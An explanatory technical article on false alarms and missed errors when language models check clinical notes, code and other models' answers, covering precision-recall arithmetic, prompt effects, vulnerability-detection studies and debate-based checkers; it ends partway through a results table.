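# False positives in language-model error detection: the precision-recall trade-off and the filters that remove false alarms

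## How false alarms and missed errors are counted

Error detection with language models means giving a model such as GPT-4 or Claude a finished piece of work and asking whether it contains errors. Researchers have tried this on clinical notes, program code, mathematical proofs, tables of data and the answers of other language models. A model used this way, alone or with others, is a *detector*, and its claim that an item (or a place in it) contains an error is a *flag*. A detector can miss a real error or raise a false alarm by flagging something correct. Many detectors catch most errors only because they flag most of what they read, while others flag little and miss many errors. The measures used to distinguish these cases predate language models and come largely from medical testing and research on document search.

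A yes-or-no check of a single item has four possible outcomes.

| | The item contains an error | The item is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Detector flags it | true positive | false positive (false alarm) |
| Detector passes it | false negative (missed error) | true negative |

"Positive" follows medical usage, where a positive test is the bad news. Van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues (2022), in *The Dutch Draw*, list 23 measures built on these four counts, many of them under several names. A handful will do:

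- *Recall* is the share of real errors that the detector flags. Medical papers call it sensitivity.
- The *false-positive rate* is the share of correct items that the detector flags. Medical papers usually give its complement, specificity, so a specificity of 90% is a false-positive rate of 10%.
- *Precision* is the share of flags that point to real errors, or positive predictive value in medical papers.
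- The *base rate* is the share of all items that really contain an error.

Recall and the false-positive rate are each calculated from a single column of the table. Precision is calculated from the top row, which includes both columns, so it depends on how many wrong and how many correct items the data contains.

### Why precision depends on the base rate

Let *b* be the base rate, *R* the recall and *F* the false-positive rate. Out of all items, a share *b* is wrong and the detector flags *R* of those, which makes the true flags a share *bR* of the whole. The correct items are a share 1 − *b*, and the detector flags *F* of those. Precision is true flags over all flags:

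precision = *bR* / (*bR* + (1 − *b*)*F*)

Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, derives the same relation using the ratio of wrong to correct items, and notes that precision sinks towards zero as errors become rare, unless the false-positive rate is exactly zero. Take a detector with 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate, and run it on 1,000 documents:

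| Wrong documents | True flags | Missed errors | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 99 | 8% |
| 100 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 50% |
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 50 | 90% |

The detector is the same in every row. With 10 wrong documents, it raises about 11 false alarms for each real error it finds. To reach even 50% precision at that base rate without losing recall, the false-positive rate would have to drop from 10% to about 0.9%. In *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model* (2026), Kim, Lee and colleagues calculated a similar ratio for hospital reports, where errors are rare. With 1% of reports wrong and 90% specificity, they found about 10 false alarms per true error. They also criticized earlier studies for testing detectors on data with an inflated share of errors. This matters because a detector with 90% precision when half the test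 documents are wrong can have 8% precision in use, as the last row of the table shows.

### Moving the operating point and improving discrimination

A detector's *operating point* is its recall and false-positive rate at the chosen setting. If the detector scores each item, the operating point depends on the threshold above which it flags an item. A language model that answers "error" or "no error" has no visible threshold, but the prompt can act like one. *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (Kamoi, Das and colleagues, 2024) introduced ReaLMistake, a benchmark of 900 answers by GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B that experts had checked for errors, and tested 12 models on it as detectors. Listing the option "error" before "no error" raised recall by an average of 16% under one wording of the question and 27% under another. The effect varied widely between models and tasks, and recall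 changed little for the strong models. Precision showed no consistent trend. When recall rises and precision stays the same, false flags increase in the same proportion as true ones.

*Discrimination* is how well a detector separates wrong items from correct ones, whatever its operating point. Better discrimination and a stricter operating point both reduce false alarms, so counting false alarms alone doesn't distinguish them. In the earlier example of 1,000 documents with 10 wrong ones, a detector with 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate raises 99 false flags and misses one error, with 8% precision. If a stricter threshold lowers recall to 70% and the false-positive rate to 2%, the detector raises about 20 false flags and precision rises to 26%, but it misses three errors. A better detector that keeps recall at 90% with the same 2% false-positive rate also raises about 20 false flags,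 but it misses only one error and has 31% precision.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall on the vertical axis against the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis, with one point for every possible threshold. At the bottom left the detector flags nothing, and at the top right it flags everything. Random flagging gives a diagonal line because it catches wrong and correct items at equal rates, while a detector that can tell them apart has a curve that bows towards the top left corner. Changing the operating point moves the detector along its curve, whereas improving discrimination raises the curve itself. The two settings of the original detector above, 90/10 and 70/2, lie on practically the same curve if the scores of wrong and correct documents form two bell curves of equal width, about 2.6 standard deviations apart. A common summary is the area under the ROC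 curve, which equals the chance that a randomly drawn wrong item gets a higher score than a randomly drawn correct one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

Neither axis of the ROC plot depends on the base rate, so the curve fairly shows how well a detector separates errors from correct text but is a poor guide to the workload the detector creates. *Evaluating Link Prediction Methods* (2015) gives an extreme example from network research, where the task is to predict new connections and the pairs that stay unconnected vastly outnumber those that connect. In a network with millions of nodes, a predictor with an area under the ROC curve of 0.99 may have very low precision at every threshold.

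A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall over the same thresholds, and it changes with the base rate. Williams trained a simple classifier, drew its curve on 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative cases, and used the formula above to predict the curve for a test set with only 500 positives. The prediction agreed well with the curve he then measured. Random flagging gives a flat line at the base rate. For the heart-pump patients in *Limitations of ROC on Imbalanced Data* (2020), 8% of whom died within 90 days, that line sits at 8%. Every precision-recall curve ends at the base rate on the right, where the detector flags everything. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) shows that the left end, where only the highest-scoring items are flagged, can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, depending on the base rate and on which items get the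 very highest scores. A stricter threshold therefore does not guarantee trustworthy flags, because any correct items with very high scores will be among the last it removes.

When one detector is better than another throughout one of the two plots, it is also better throughout the other, as Davis and Goadrich (2006) proved in *The relationship between Precision-Recall and ROC curves*. They also warn against joining points on a precision-recall plot with straight lines. If half of the 1,000 documents are run at the lenient setting and half at the strict one, the expected result is 8 true flags and about 59 false ones. That gives a precision of 12%, while a straight line between the two settings would give 17% at its midpoint.

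The choice of where on either curve to run a detector depends on how much harm a missed error does. *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems* (2024) notes that neither the curves nor the areas under them settle this choice, and recommends plotting precision and recall for the share of positives expected in the population where the detector will be used.

### F1, F2 and the detector that flags everything

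Many papers compress precision and recall into one number, the F-score. F1 is their harmonic mean, which stays low if either of them is low. F2 is a weighted version that leans towards recall. With TP, FP and FN for the counts of true positives, false positives and false negatives:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall) = 5TP / (5TP + FP + 4FN)

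F1 gives a missed error and a false alarm the same weight, while F2 gives a missed error four times the weight of a false alarm. Neither score counts true negatives, so a detector gets no direct credit for leaving correct work alone. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) concentrate on F2 in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* because they regard catching all the errors as critical to the task.

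A detector that flags every item without reading any has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the base rate *b*. Its F1 is therefore 2*b*/(1 + *b*), and its F2 is 5*b*/(4*b* + 1).

| Base rate | F1 of flagging everything | F2 of flagging everything |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 10% | 18% | 36% |
| 50% | 67% | 83% |
| 62% | 77% | 89% |
| 80% | 89% | 95% |

A detector that flags blindly gets its highest expected F1 by flagging everything, as Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) prove in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*. If *a* items are wrong, making up a share *b* of the total, and the detector flags *c* items, its expected F1 is 2*cb*/(*a* + *c*), which rises with every further flag. Van de Bijl and colleagues extend the result to F2 and the other F-beta scores. Lipton and colleagues also show that a detector whose scores are accurate probabilities gets its best F1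 by flagging every item whose probability of being wrong is more than half of that best F1. Since F1 cannot exceed 1, the threshold is never above 50%, and tuning for F1 will often mean flagging items that are more likely correct than wrong.

Papers often use a weaker baseline, which is flagging at random at a rate equal to the base rate. *MoVa* (2025), a paper on classifying moral values in text, shows that precision, recall and F1 then all equal the base rate. Kamoi and colleagues compare their detectors with this random baseline, which has an F1 of 62 to 63 on the GPT-4 answers in ReaLMistake. Flagging every answer would score about 77. In their test, the 2024 version of GPT-4 reached an F1 of 70.9 on maths word problems, which is better than flagging at random but worse than flagging everything.

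That GPT-4 detector was still useful. Its precision was 89% and its recall 60%, which at that base rate implies a false-positive rate of only about 12%. It therefore flagged wrong answers at about five times the rate of correct ones, whereas a blind detector would flag both at the same rate. Van de Bijl and colleagues call it a major warning sign when a model scores below the blind baseline. That is good advice, but when most items are wrong, the problem may lie more in the score than in the model, because F1 then rewards flagging almost regardless of which items are flagged.

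F2 rewards flagging everything even more than F1 does. Chen and colleagues tested single models and several forms of debate between models on the same GPT-4 answers, and the best average F2 in their main comparison was 86.3. Flagging everything would have scored about 89, and the human experts averaged only slightly more, 89.4 across the three tasks. An F1 or F2 score is therefore nearly impossible to interpret without the flag-everything score at the same base rate.

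### What counts as one item

All of these figures depend on what counts as an item, which may be a document, a sentence, a table cell or a single review comment. The same detector scores very differently under each choice.

Kim and colleagues count by report, so a flagged report with a confirmed error is a true positive. Their main test set has 1,000 reports of about 43 sentences each. Suppose 10 of these reports each contain one wrong sentence, and a detector flags 9 of those sentences plus one correct sentence in each of 99 error-free reports. Precision is 8% whether counted by report or by sentence. But the false-positive rate is 10% by report and 0.23% by sentence, because the 99 false alarms are spread over almost 43,000 correct sentences rather than 990 error-free reports. The base rate also falls, from 1% of reports to about 0.02% of sentences. A tiny false-positive rate per sentence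 or per cell therefore doesn't mean reviewers will have little to do.

Small false-alarm rates per sentence also add up over a long document. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of correct sentences, independently of one another, it will raise at least one false alarm in about a quarter of 28-sentence documents and 45% of 60-sentence ones. The radiology data fit this pattern. With a single prompt, the detector falsely flagged 17 of 250 X-ray reports, which average 28 sentences, and 85 of 250 CT reports, which average 60. Ultrasound and MRI reports fell in between, both in length and in the number falsely flagged. Reports on different kinds of scan differ in more than length, so length may not fully explain the pattern.

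Counting by document can credit a detector that is right for the wrong reason. Kamoi and colleagues count by whole response, and when they read the explanations by hand, they found that open-source models often gave faulty reasoning even when the verdict was correct. Counting by location would turn some of those true positives into a false alarm plus a missed error.

When a detector writes review comments, nobody can list all the comments it was right not to make. Without that count of true negatives, there is no false-positive rate, and false alarms can be measured only by precision or by their number per document. Evaluators must also decide whether three correct comments on the same bug count as three true positives or one. Counting them as three raises precision even though the detector found no additional bugs.

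The definition of an error also changes the base rate. In ReaLMistake, 62.9% of GPT-4's fact-checking answers contain an error, but only 5.7% fail to follow an instruction. Flagging every answer gives an F1 of 77 if all errors count, but 11 if only failures to follow instructions count.

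## Why a single model flags too much, or too little

A single model may flag too much because the prompt's wording favors finding fault, because the model doesn't check context that would show the item is correct, because "error" is loosely defined, or because one document contains many claims to check. The evidence is strongest for the prompt's wording and weakest for loose definitions. Other models, sometimes with the same prompt, miss most of the errors they read.

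### Requests that lean towards finding fault

Kamoi and colleagues tested two kinds of prompt on ReaLMistake, with the same definition of an error in both. One kind asked the model to detect the errors in an answer, which implies that there are some, and the other asked whether the answer was valid. Asking for errors gave 16.9% higher recall on average, but the wording barely affected the strong models, as was also true of the order of the options.

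Asking for an explanation and a fix can have a much larger effect. Jin and Chen (2025), in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, gave three models short Python programs with their written specifications and asked whether the code met the requirement. Every program was correct. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, GPT-4o rejected 48% of the programs when it only had to answer yes or no, 78% when it also had to explain its answer, and 89% when it had to supply a fix as well. The rate rose less for the other two models, from 22% to 33% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 41% to 47% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

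With no faulty programs in the test, a model that approved everything would have scored perfectly, and nobody could tell whether the longer prompts also caught more bugs. The follow-up fills that gap. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, paired each correct program with a buggy version and tested five models. (They treat correct code as the positive class, so what they call a false negative is a false positive here.) The results on the 164 HumanEval tasks were:

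| Model | False-positive rate, verdict only | Recall, verdict only | False-positive rate, with explanation and fix | Recall, with explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 98% | 73% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26% | 98% | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26% | 91% | 34% | 95% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 36% | 93% | 49% | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 83% | 84% | 94% |

With the longer prompt, GPT-4o caught the four bugs it had missed but raised 77 more false alarms. Most of the change in the table is movement along the ROC curve. If the scores of correct and buggy programs form two bell curves of equal width, Gemini's results imply a gap of about 2.0 standard deviations between them under both prompts, and Mistral's results imply gaps of 1.9 and 1.7. The longer prompt made these models more likely to reject code, but no better at distinguishing correct programs from buggy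 ones.

In both studies the model had to give its verdict first and the explanation afterwards. A model that answers directly therefore can't have talked itself into the rejection while explaining it, and the request alone must have shifted the verdict. Jin and Chen put this down to a bias towards assuming that defects exist. The layout of the prompt may contribute, since two of its three steps apply only if the answer is no, but they did not test that. GPT-4o's explanations do suggest that some rejections rested on no particular defect. Among 61 cases where its explanation contradicted its verdict, 93% were rejections with an explanation that spoke for the code. (GPT-4o also did the labelling.)

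The size of the effect is hard to predict, so its direction is more reliable than any single rate. Llama's false-positive rate jumped when it had to explain its verdict and rose no further when it also had to propose a fix, while Mistral rejected slightly fewer correct programs when asked only to explain. The baseline also varies between studies. When asked only for a verdict on HumanEval, GPT-4o rejected 48% of correct programs in the 2025 study and 26% in the 2026 one.

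A long prompt is not harmful in itself. In the 2025 study, Jin and Chen also tried two prompts without the fix. The first had the model list the obligations in the specification and check each one. The second had it describe the required and actual behaviour separately, then compare them. On HumanEval, the first prompt cut GPT-4o's false-positive rate from 48% to 28%, and the second cut it to 15%. On MBPP, a larger set of basic Python problems, the first prompt raised the rate from 36% to 52%. The reductions may have come with more missed bugs, which these tests could not measure because all of the programs were correct too.

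### Context the model did not use

Code that looks dangerous on its own is often harmless because of something elsewhere in the project. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, using 24 open-source projects and modules, including parts of the Linux kernel. They ran five specialised detectors built on language models (RepoAudit, KNighter, IRIS, LLMDFA and INFERROI), two general coding agents (OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code) and four traditional analysers (CodeQL, Semgrep, SpotBugs and the Clang Static Analyzer). Of 6,442 sampled warnings, 5,896 (92%) were false. Codex labelled the warnings, and its labels were right in 94% of the 621 cases the researchers checked by hand.

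To find out why the warnings were false, the researchers spent more than 150 hours on 355 reports and drew up eight causes. Codex then assigned one cause to each false positive. Adding up the published counts by type of tool gives these shares:

| Cause of the false positive | Language-model tools (4,008) | Traditional tools (1,888) | All (5,896) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless code taken for a security-relevant point | 75% | 38% | 63% |
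| Context cut off between functions, files or modules | 8% | 28% | 15% |
| A safeguard or clean-up step overlooked | 9% | 10% | 9% |
| A route through the code that cannot occur | 5% | 11% | 7% |
| Four other causes | 3% | 13% | 6% |

The share for cut-off context is probably too low. Each false positive was assigned a single cause, and misidentified code was checked first, so a warning with both faults counted only as misidentified code. A single tool, IRIS running on GPT-4, also produced 1,640 of the 3,734 cases in the top row. IRIS has a model label which functions in a project let in untrusted data and which perform sensitive operations, then searches for paths between them. If the model labels too many functions, the search returns a very large number of paths.

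Claude Code raised a false alarm in the Linux memory code because it judged a function without considering its caller. The function could return early without releasing memory it had allocated, so Claude Code reported a leak, but the caller releases that memory whenever the call fails. Claude Code had the whole repository and could have opened the caller, so access to context does not guarantee that a detector will use it.

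Codex seems to have investigated more before raising a warning. It made about 32 tool calls per warning, such as searches and file reads, against 21 for Claude Code. Only 9 of its 44 warnings were false, compared with 103 of Claude Code's 131. Codex judged its own warnings, but the rule for choosing which labels to check by hand should have covered nearly all 44. Li and colleagues suggest that the extra work per warning explains the difference, which is plausible, though the two agents also run on different models. Codex's caution did not make it miss more of a separate set of 110 known vulnerabilities in C and C++ code, of which it found 66 and Claude Code 65. It did make Codex miss more of the 155 in Java code, of which it found 99 and Claude Code 127.

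A stronger model helped only where it changed the step that caused the excess warnings. When the researchers replaced GPT-4 with GPT-5.4 inside IRIS, its warnings on 12 Java projects fell from 2,789 to 268, and the share of sampled warnings that were false fell from 98% to 79%. IRIS also found fewer of the 105 known vulnerabilities, 33 instead of 43. In RepoAudit and INFERROI, more than 95% of warnings were still false with the same model.

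Tools also miss real errors when they lack context. The researchers gave four of the tools a list of each project's own functions for allocating and releasing memory, then tested them on 50 known memory leaks. Codex's recall rose from 68% to 90%, Claude Code's from 80% to 96%, and RepoAudit's from 0% to 48%.

### Loose definitions of an error

If a prompt doesn't define an error, a model can flag clumsy wording, an unusual name or a slow but correct method. Jin and Chen told their models to ignore indentation and missing type hints, evidently to prevent this kind of false alarm. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026), a study of how language models make forecasts, uses Claude Haiku 4.5 as a fact-checker with the broader instruction "When in doubt, default to CORRECT", and tells it not to penalise hedging. The "when in doubt" instruction discourages flagging, but its effect is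 unknown without a run that omits it.

Nitpicks are rare when the definition of an error is tight. Jin and Chen sorted the explanations for 4,190 rejections of correct code. Of these, 48% reported faulty logic, often without a counterexample that anyone could check. Another 14% relied on an invented requirement, 13% reported a mistake at a boundary (such as "less than" where "at most" belonged), and 12% were based on a misreading of the specification. Complaints about speed, style and rounding made up only a small part of the rest. In the vulnerability study, where each tool looked for named classes of weakness, only 4 of the 5,896 false positives came from going outside the requested class or the instructions.

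Models may also invent requirements because the specification is vague. When asked only for a verdict, all five models rejected more correct programs on MBPP than on HumanEval. This may be because MBPP descriptions are often a single sentence, which leaves more gaps to fill, while HumanEval's usually include worked examples. The tasks differ in other ways too, so this explanation is a guess. Jin and Chen also acknowledge that a reference program may follow only one of several valid readings of its specification. If a model rejects the program based on another reading, that counts as a false positive on the benchmark, even though a human reviewer might have raised the same objection.

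People also raise false alarms when the standard is fuzzy. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 participants one example of a model's reasoning about a moral scenario and asked whether it contained a factual or logical error. Of those who read reasoning in which a model and two annotators had found no errors, 15.5% said it contained one.

### Many claims in one document

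Small false-positive rates add up over the claims or sentences in a document. If a detector checks 20 claims per document and has an independent 5% chance of wrongly flagging each correct one, it will raise at least one false alarm in 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64% of error-free documents. To reduce that to 5%, it would need a false-positive rate per claim of about 0.26%.

The same arithmetic makes recall look higher than it is. If a document has one wrong claim and 19 correct ones, a detector that never recognises the wrong claim will still flag the document 62% of the time because of false alarms on the correct claims. Unless someone checks which claim it flagged, its recall will appear to be 62%.

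The independence assumption is weak because false alarms often share a cause, so they cluster in some documents and are absent from others. The average is still one false flag per correct document, but fewer correct documents have any. The vulnerability study includes an extreme example from CodeQL, a traditional tool. CodeQL raised 6,345 warnings on gpac, a multimedia project, and 4,827 of them came from one convention. Certain gpac functions never return an empty pointer, so the code that calls them doesn't check for one. A detector that doesn't account for a convention like this will raise false alarms wherever the convention applies.

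### Five models with the same prompt

Some of the difference between detectors comes from the model alone. In *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering*, Pusch, Courtiol and Conrad (2026) wrote 90 queries for a small database of films, 15 correct and 75 with a planted fault, such as a relationship pointing the wrong way or an actor who "eats" a film. Five models had to explain each query and flag any faults, and the prompt named some of the faults to look for.

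| Model | False flags on 15 correct queries | 95% interval for the false-positive rate | Faults flagged in 75 faulty queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 70B (run locally) | 7 (47%) | 25–70% | 51 (68%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5 (33%) | 15–58% | 64 (85%) |
| o1-preview | 1 (7%) | 1–30% | 66 (88%) |
| o3-mini | 0 | 0–20% | 58 (77%) |
| DeepSeek Reasoner (through its API) | 0 | 0–20% | 67 (89%) |

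Fifteen correct queries are too few to estimate a false-positive rate precisely. A detector with a true rate of 10% would raise no false flags on all 15 about one time in five. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Pusch and colleagues found no significant difference in false flags between any two models. The interval for DeepSeek-R1 70B's false-positive rate is so wide that, if one query in ten were faulty, the model's precision could be anywhere from 10% to 23%, even if its recall were known exactly. One author also scored all the answers by hand.

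The test still shows that a prompt that leans towards finding fault doesn't make every model over-flag. Every model had to explain the query and had a list of faults to look for, yet two raised no false flags while catching 77% and 89% of the faults. A high false-positive rate also doesn't always mean that a model applies a strict standard. DeepSeek-R1 70B raised the most false flags and also missed the most faults, which suggests it was poor at telling faulty queries from sound ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's five false flags are harder to interpret. When a query left out the type of an item and gave it a misleading name, Claude noticed in 79% of cases, and no other model did in more than half. Its readiness to flag may have helped it catch these faults.

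### Models that miss most errors

ReaLMistake showed the opposite failure. Kamoi and colleagues wanted natural mistakes that experts could agree on, so they designed three tasks that models often got wrong. In one, a model writes a maths word problem that meets several requirements, and solves it. In another, it checks every piece of information in a claim against a supplied text. In the third, it decides whether a factual question, which may contain a small false premise, is answerable. GPT-4 wrote 420 of the answers and Llama 2 70B wrote the other 480. Fourteen annotators spent about 90 hours labelling them.

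The table gives recall followed by the false-positive rate on GPT-4's answers. The false-positive rates are approximate because they are calculated from the published precision, recall and base rates, averaged over four prompts.

| Detector | Maths problems | Fact-checking | Answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (January 2024) | 60% / 12% | 12% / 1% | 13% / 3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 36% / 3% | 39% / 18% | 26% / 14% |
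| Llama 2 70B | 75% / 46% | 83% / 85% | 79% / 69% |

Human experts, tested on 35 answers per task, caught between 82% and 96% of the errors. GPT-4 missed almost nine in ten errors on two of the tasks, but when it flagged an answer it was usually right. Llama 2 had high recall because it flagged nearly everything, and on fact-checking it flagged correct answers about as often as wrong ones. Across all 12 models, those ranked higher on a public chat leaderboard tended to have higher precision and lower recall. Sampling several verdicts from one model, taking a majority vote among models, and adding written evaluation steps all failed to improve detection.

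GPT-4 may have missed some errors because they were the kind it makes itself. It caught 87%, 55% and 62% of the errors in Llama 2's answers on the three tasks, a far larger share than it caught in its own. If Llama 2's errors were easier to spot, Claude 3 Opus should also have caught a larger share of them than of GPT-4's, but on fact-checking and answerable questions it caught a smaller share (33% and 13%). The benchmark was not built to test whether models miss their own kinds of error.

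Recall also depends on the kind of error. In the study of moral reasoning, Park and colleagues planted contradictions, invented details and omissions. Participants noticed about two-thirds of the contradictions and inventions but only 39% of the omissions, and models that read text and images showed the same weakness. A fact-check that skips part of a claim is wrong by omission, which may be one reason recall was so low on that task.

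These scores describe models from 2023 and early 2024. The clearest sign of progress in single models since then comes from BIG-Bench Mistake, a related benchmark in which a model has to find the first wrong step in a worked solution to a task such as sorting words or multistep arithmetic. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, beat ordinary models of similar and even larger size and come close to the maximum score on some tasks. But sorting words is very different from checking a fact against a source, and Kamoi and colleagues built ReaLMistake partly because they thought tasks like word sorting had little practical value. Models also still miss errors in harder work. Codex and Claude Code missed between 18% and 41% of the known vulnerabilities, depending on the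 agent and the programming language.

### What sets the direction

The model, the prompt and the task can each make a detector flag too much or too little. The evidence is firmest for the prompt, because Jin and Chen changed the request while keeping the models and programs the same. For the task, the best evidence comes from ReaLMistake, where GPT-4 caught most errors in maths problems but missed nearly all errors in fact-checking. Models differ in every study here, but stronger models don't always flag less. They did in ReaLMistake, but GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected a quarter or more of the correct HumanEval programs even when asked only for a verdict.

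The reasons behind these patterns are less certain. Nobody has shown why a request for a fix changes a verdict that comes before the fix. One test would be to require equally long answers after a yes and after a no. The causes given in the vulnerability study were diagnosed after the fact. Showing the detector the function it had overlooked and asking again would show how many false flags depended on that oversight. Judging the same items under a strict and a vague standard would similarly test the effect of a loose definition. Without such tests, a team that sees too many false alarms can't infer the cause from the false-positive rate alone and will have to read a sample of the flags.

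## What debate between models does to the number of flags

Debate between models can raise the number of flags, lower it, or change which items get flagged while leaving the number about the same. In one recent study, debating models flagged 83% of a set of clinical notes. In another, competitive debate made a pair of models miss errors that both had caught when working alone. In a third, a model acting as critic left the number of flags almost unchanged, but far more of them pointed to real errors. The three designs differ in which position each model has to argue and what evidence the models can check.

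### How a debate checker reaches a verdict

A typical debate checker works in four steps:

1. Two models, or two instances of the same model, read the item separately. Each gives a verdict and its reasons.
2. A program compares the verdicts. In many designs, agreement ends the process.
3. If the models disagree, each reads the other's argument and replies, usually for a fixed number of rounds.
4. A judge, which is another model instance, reads the exchange and decides whether to flag the item.

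Some designs have no judge. The models may revise their answers until they agree, or one model may propose flags and revise them after a critic objects.

How a judge settles disagreements strongly affects both recall and the false-positive rate. Suppose two detectors each have 70% recall and a 20% false-positive rate, and make their mistakes independently. If the judge always sides with the detector that flags, the pair catches 91% of errors and flags 36% of correct items. If it always sides with the detector that passes the item, those rates fall to 49% and 4%. Real models make some of the same mistakes, so combining them changes the rates less, but a judge's preference for flagging or passing will still raise or lower the number of flags.

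### Debate over clinical notes

*BLUEmed* (You, Tran and colleagues, 2026) tested a debate checker on 597 clinical notes from MEDEC, a public benchmark. Medical experts had inserted an error, such as a wrong diagnosis or drug, into 311 of the notes, and the other 286 were correct. The main comparison used GPT-4o for every role.

The full system, BLUEmed, breaks the note into three to five search queries and runs them against two health references, Mayo Clinic and WebMD, using both stored passages and the live websites. One "expert" model receives the five best passages from Mayo Clinic and the other the five best from WebMD, so a misleading passage is less likely to affect both. Each expert writes up to 300 words naming the wrong term, the right term and the clinical consequences, then gives a verdict and a confidence score.

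The experts skip the second round if neither flags the note, or if both flag the same term and propose the same correction. Otherwise, each replies to the other's argument. The judge then reads the arguments and a new set of passages from both references. It does not see the note, because the designers wanted it to weigh the arguments rather than form its own view of the case. Finally, fixed rules can withdraw the flag.

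You et al. compared this system with a debate that had no retrieval and with single models that had retrieval. The counts and false-positive rates below are calculated from their published percentages for prompts without worked examples.

| System | Notes flagged | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model with Mayo Clinic passages | 298 | 58% | 41% | 61% | 59.4 |
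| Single model with WebMD passages | 327 | 62% | 47% | 59% | 60.5 |
| Debate without retrieval | 496 | 87% | 79% | 54% | 66.9 |
| Full BLUEmed system | 268 | 62% | 26% | 72% | 66.7 |
| Flagging every note | 597 | 100% | 100% | 52% | 68.5 |

Debate without retrieval caught 270 of the 311 errors, but it also flagged 226 of the 286 correct notes. It classified 55% of the notes correctly, only three percentage points more than flagging everything would. This weakness doesn't show in F1. Debate scored slightly higher than the full system despite raising three times as many false alarms, and flagging every note would have scored higher than both. Flagging every note would also have beaten the best F1 in the main comparison, 68.3, which the full system achieved with worked examples.

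The full system cut false flags by more than a stricter threshold alone would explain. Withdrawing the debate's flags at random until recall fell to 62% would leave about 162 false flags and keep precision at 54%. Raising a threshold should do a little better. If the scores of wrong and correct notes form two bell curves of equal width, the debate would produce about 143 false flags at 62% recall, compared with the full system's 75. On the same assumption, the gap between the curves grew from about 0.3 standard deviations to 0.9. The published area under the ROC curve also rose, from 0.60 to 0.70.

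Better discrimination doesn't make the system precise in ordinary use. More than half of the test notes contained an error. If only 5% had contained one, the full system's precision would have been about 11%.

The experiment can't show which part of the full system made the difference. The system adds retrieval, a judge with its own evidence and the rule layer, but You and colleagues did not test retrieval and the rules separately. They also did not test a single model without retrieval. That model might also have flagged most of the notes, which would mean the cause was the missing evidence or the prompt rather than the debate.

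The prompt is a plausible cause. You et al. write in their description of the method that the experts presume a note is correct unless they find an obvious and clinically significant error. But the prompt in the appendix gives nearly the opposite instruction, "Do not default to CORRECT."

Adding five worked examples to the prompt made the single models flag far fewer notes. Their recall fell from about 60% to below 30%, and their false-positive rates fell from 41% and 47% to about 10%. Debate without retrieval changed only slightly, to 80% recall and a 70% false-positive rate. The full system improved slightly on both measures, correctly classifying about nine more of the 597 notes.

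When other models replaced GPT-4o, adding examples could push the full system towards flagging far more notes or missing far more errors. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, examples raised recall from 63% to 83% but also raised the false-positive rate from 24% to 78%. The system then flagged 482 of the 597 notes despite having retrieval, debate and the rule layer, so retrieval and rules do not always prevent over-flagging. With Qwen3 4B, a much smaller model, examples reduced recall from 42% to 4%.

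In BLUEmed, You and colleagues also make the general claim that debate without outside evidence over-flags, but the two papers they cite give it little support. The first is a 2024 paper by Kenton and colleagues on weak models judging strong ones. As Chen and colleagues describe it, that paper found that a weak model could pick the correct answer after reading a debate between stronger models, which is not a finding about over-flagging. The second is a 2009 paper by Cormack, Clarke and Buettcher on reciprocal rank fusion, a method for merging ranked search results, and it predates large language models by years. BLUEmed uses this method to merge its own search results, so the citation may have the wrong number. The main support for the claim is therefore BLUEmed's own baseline.

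### Competing, agreeing and collaborating

Chen and colleagues (2025, since revised) found that debate could also make models flag too few errors. They used ReaLMistake, a benchmark for detecting errors in answers by GPT-4 and Llama 2.

Debate seemed likely to help because different models tend to fail on different answers. If a judge always sided with whichever model was right, pairing GPT-4 with Llama 2 would remove more than 30% of the mistakes made by the better of the two, while pairing Llama 2 with its relative Llama 3.1 would remove almost none.

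Chen and colleagues compared three kinds of debate. In competitive debate, one model defends the verdict "error", the other defends "no error", and each tries to persuade the judge. In consensus debate, the models take up each other's points and try to agree. In collaborative debate, their own version, the debaters still defend different verdicts but are instructed to look for what the other missed, accept valid points and help the judge reach the right answer.

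The table gives recall followed by the false-positive rate for two pairs of models on GPT-4's answers. The first model in each pair also acted as the judge. The published F1 and F2 scores determine precision and recall. They also determine the number of false flags, because 87 of the 140 answers in each of these two tasks contain an error.

| Detector | Maths problems | Answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
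| GPT-4o mini alone | 98% / 83% | 78% / 74% |
| Llama 3.1 70B alone | 99% / 83% | 71% / 62% |
| Competitive debate between them | 66% / 51% | 39% / 26% |
| Collaborative debate between them | 100% / 91% | 90% / 79% |
| QwQ-32B alone | 87% / 32% | 53% / 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 85% / 28% | 54% / 32% |
| Competitive debate between them | 54% / 19% | 21% / 30% |
| Collaborative debate between them | 94% / 32% | 67% / 38% |

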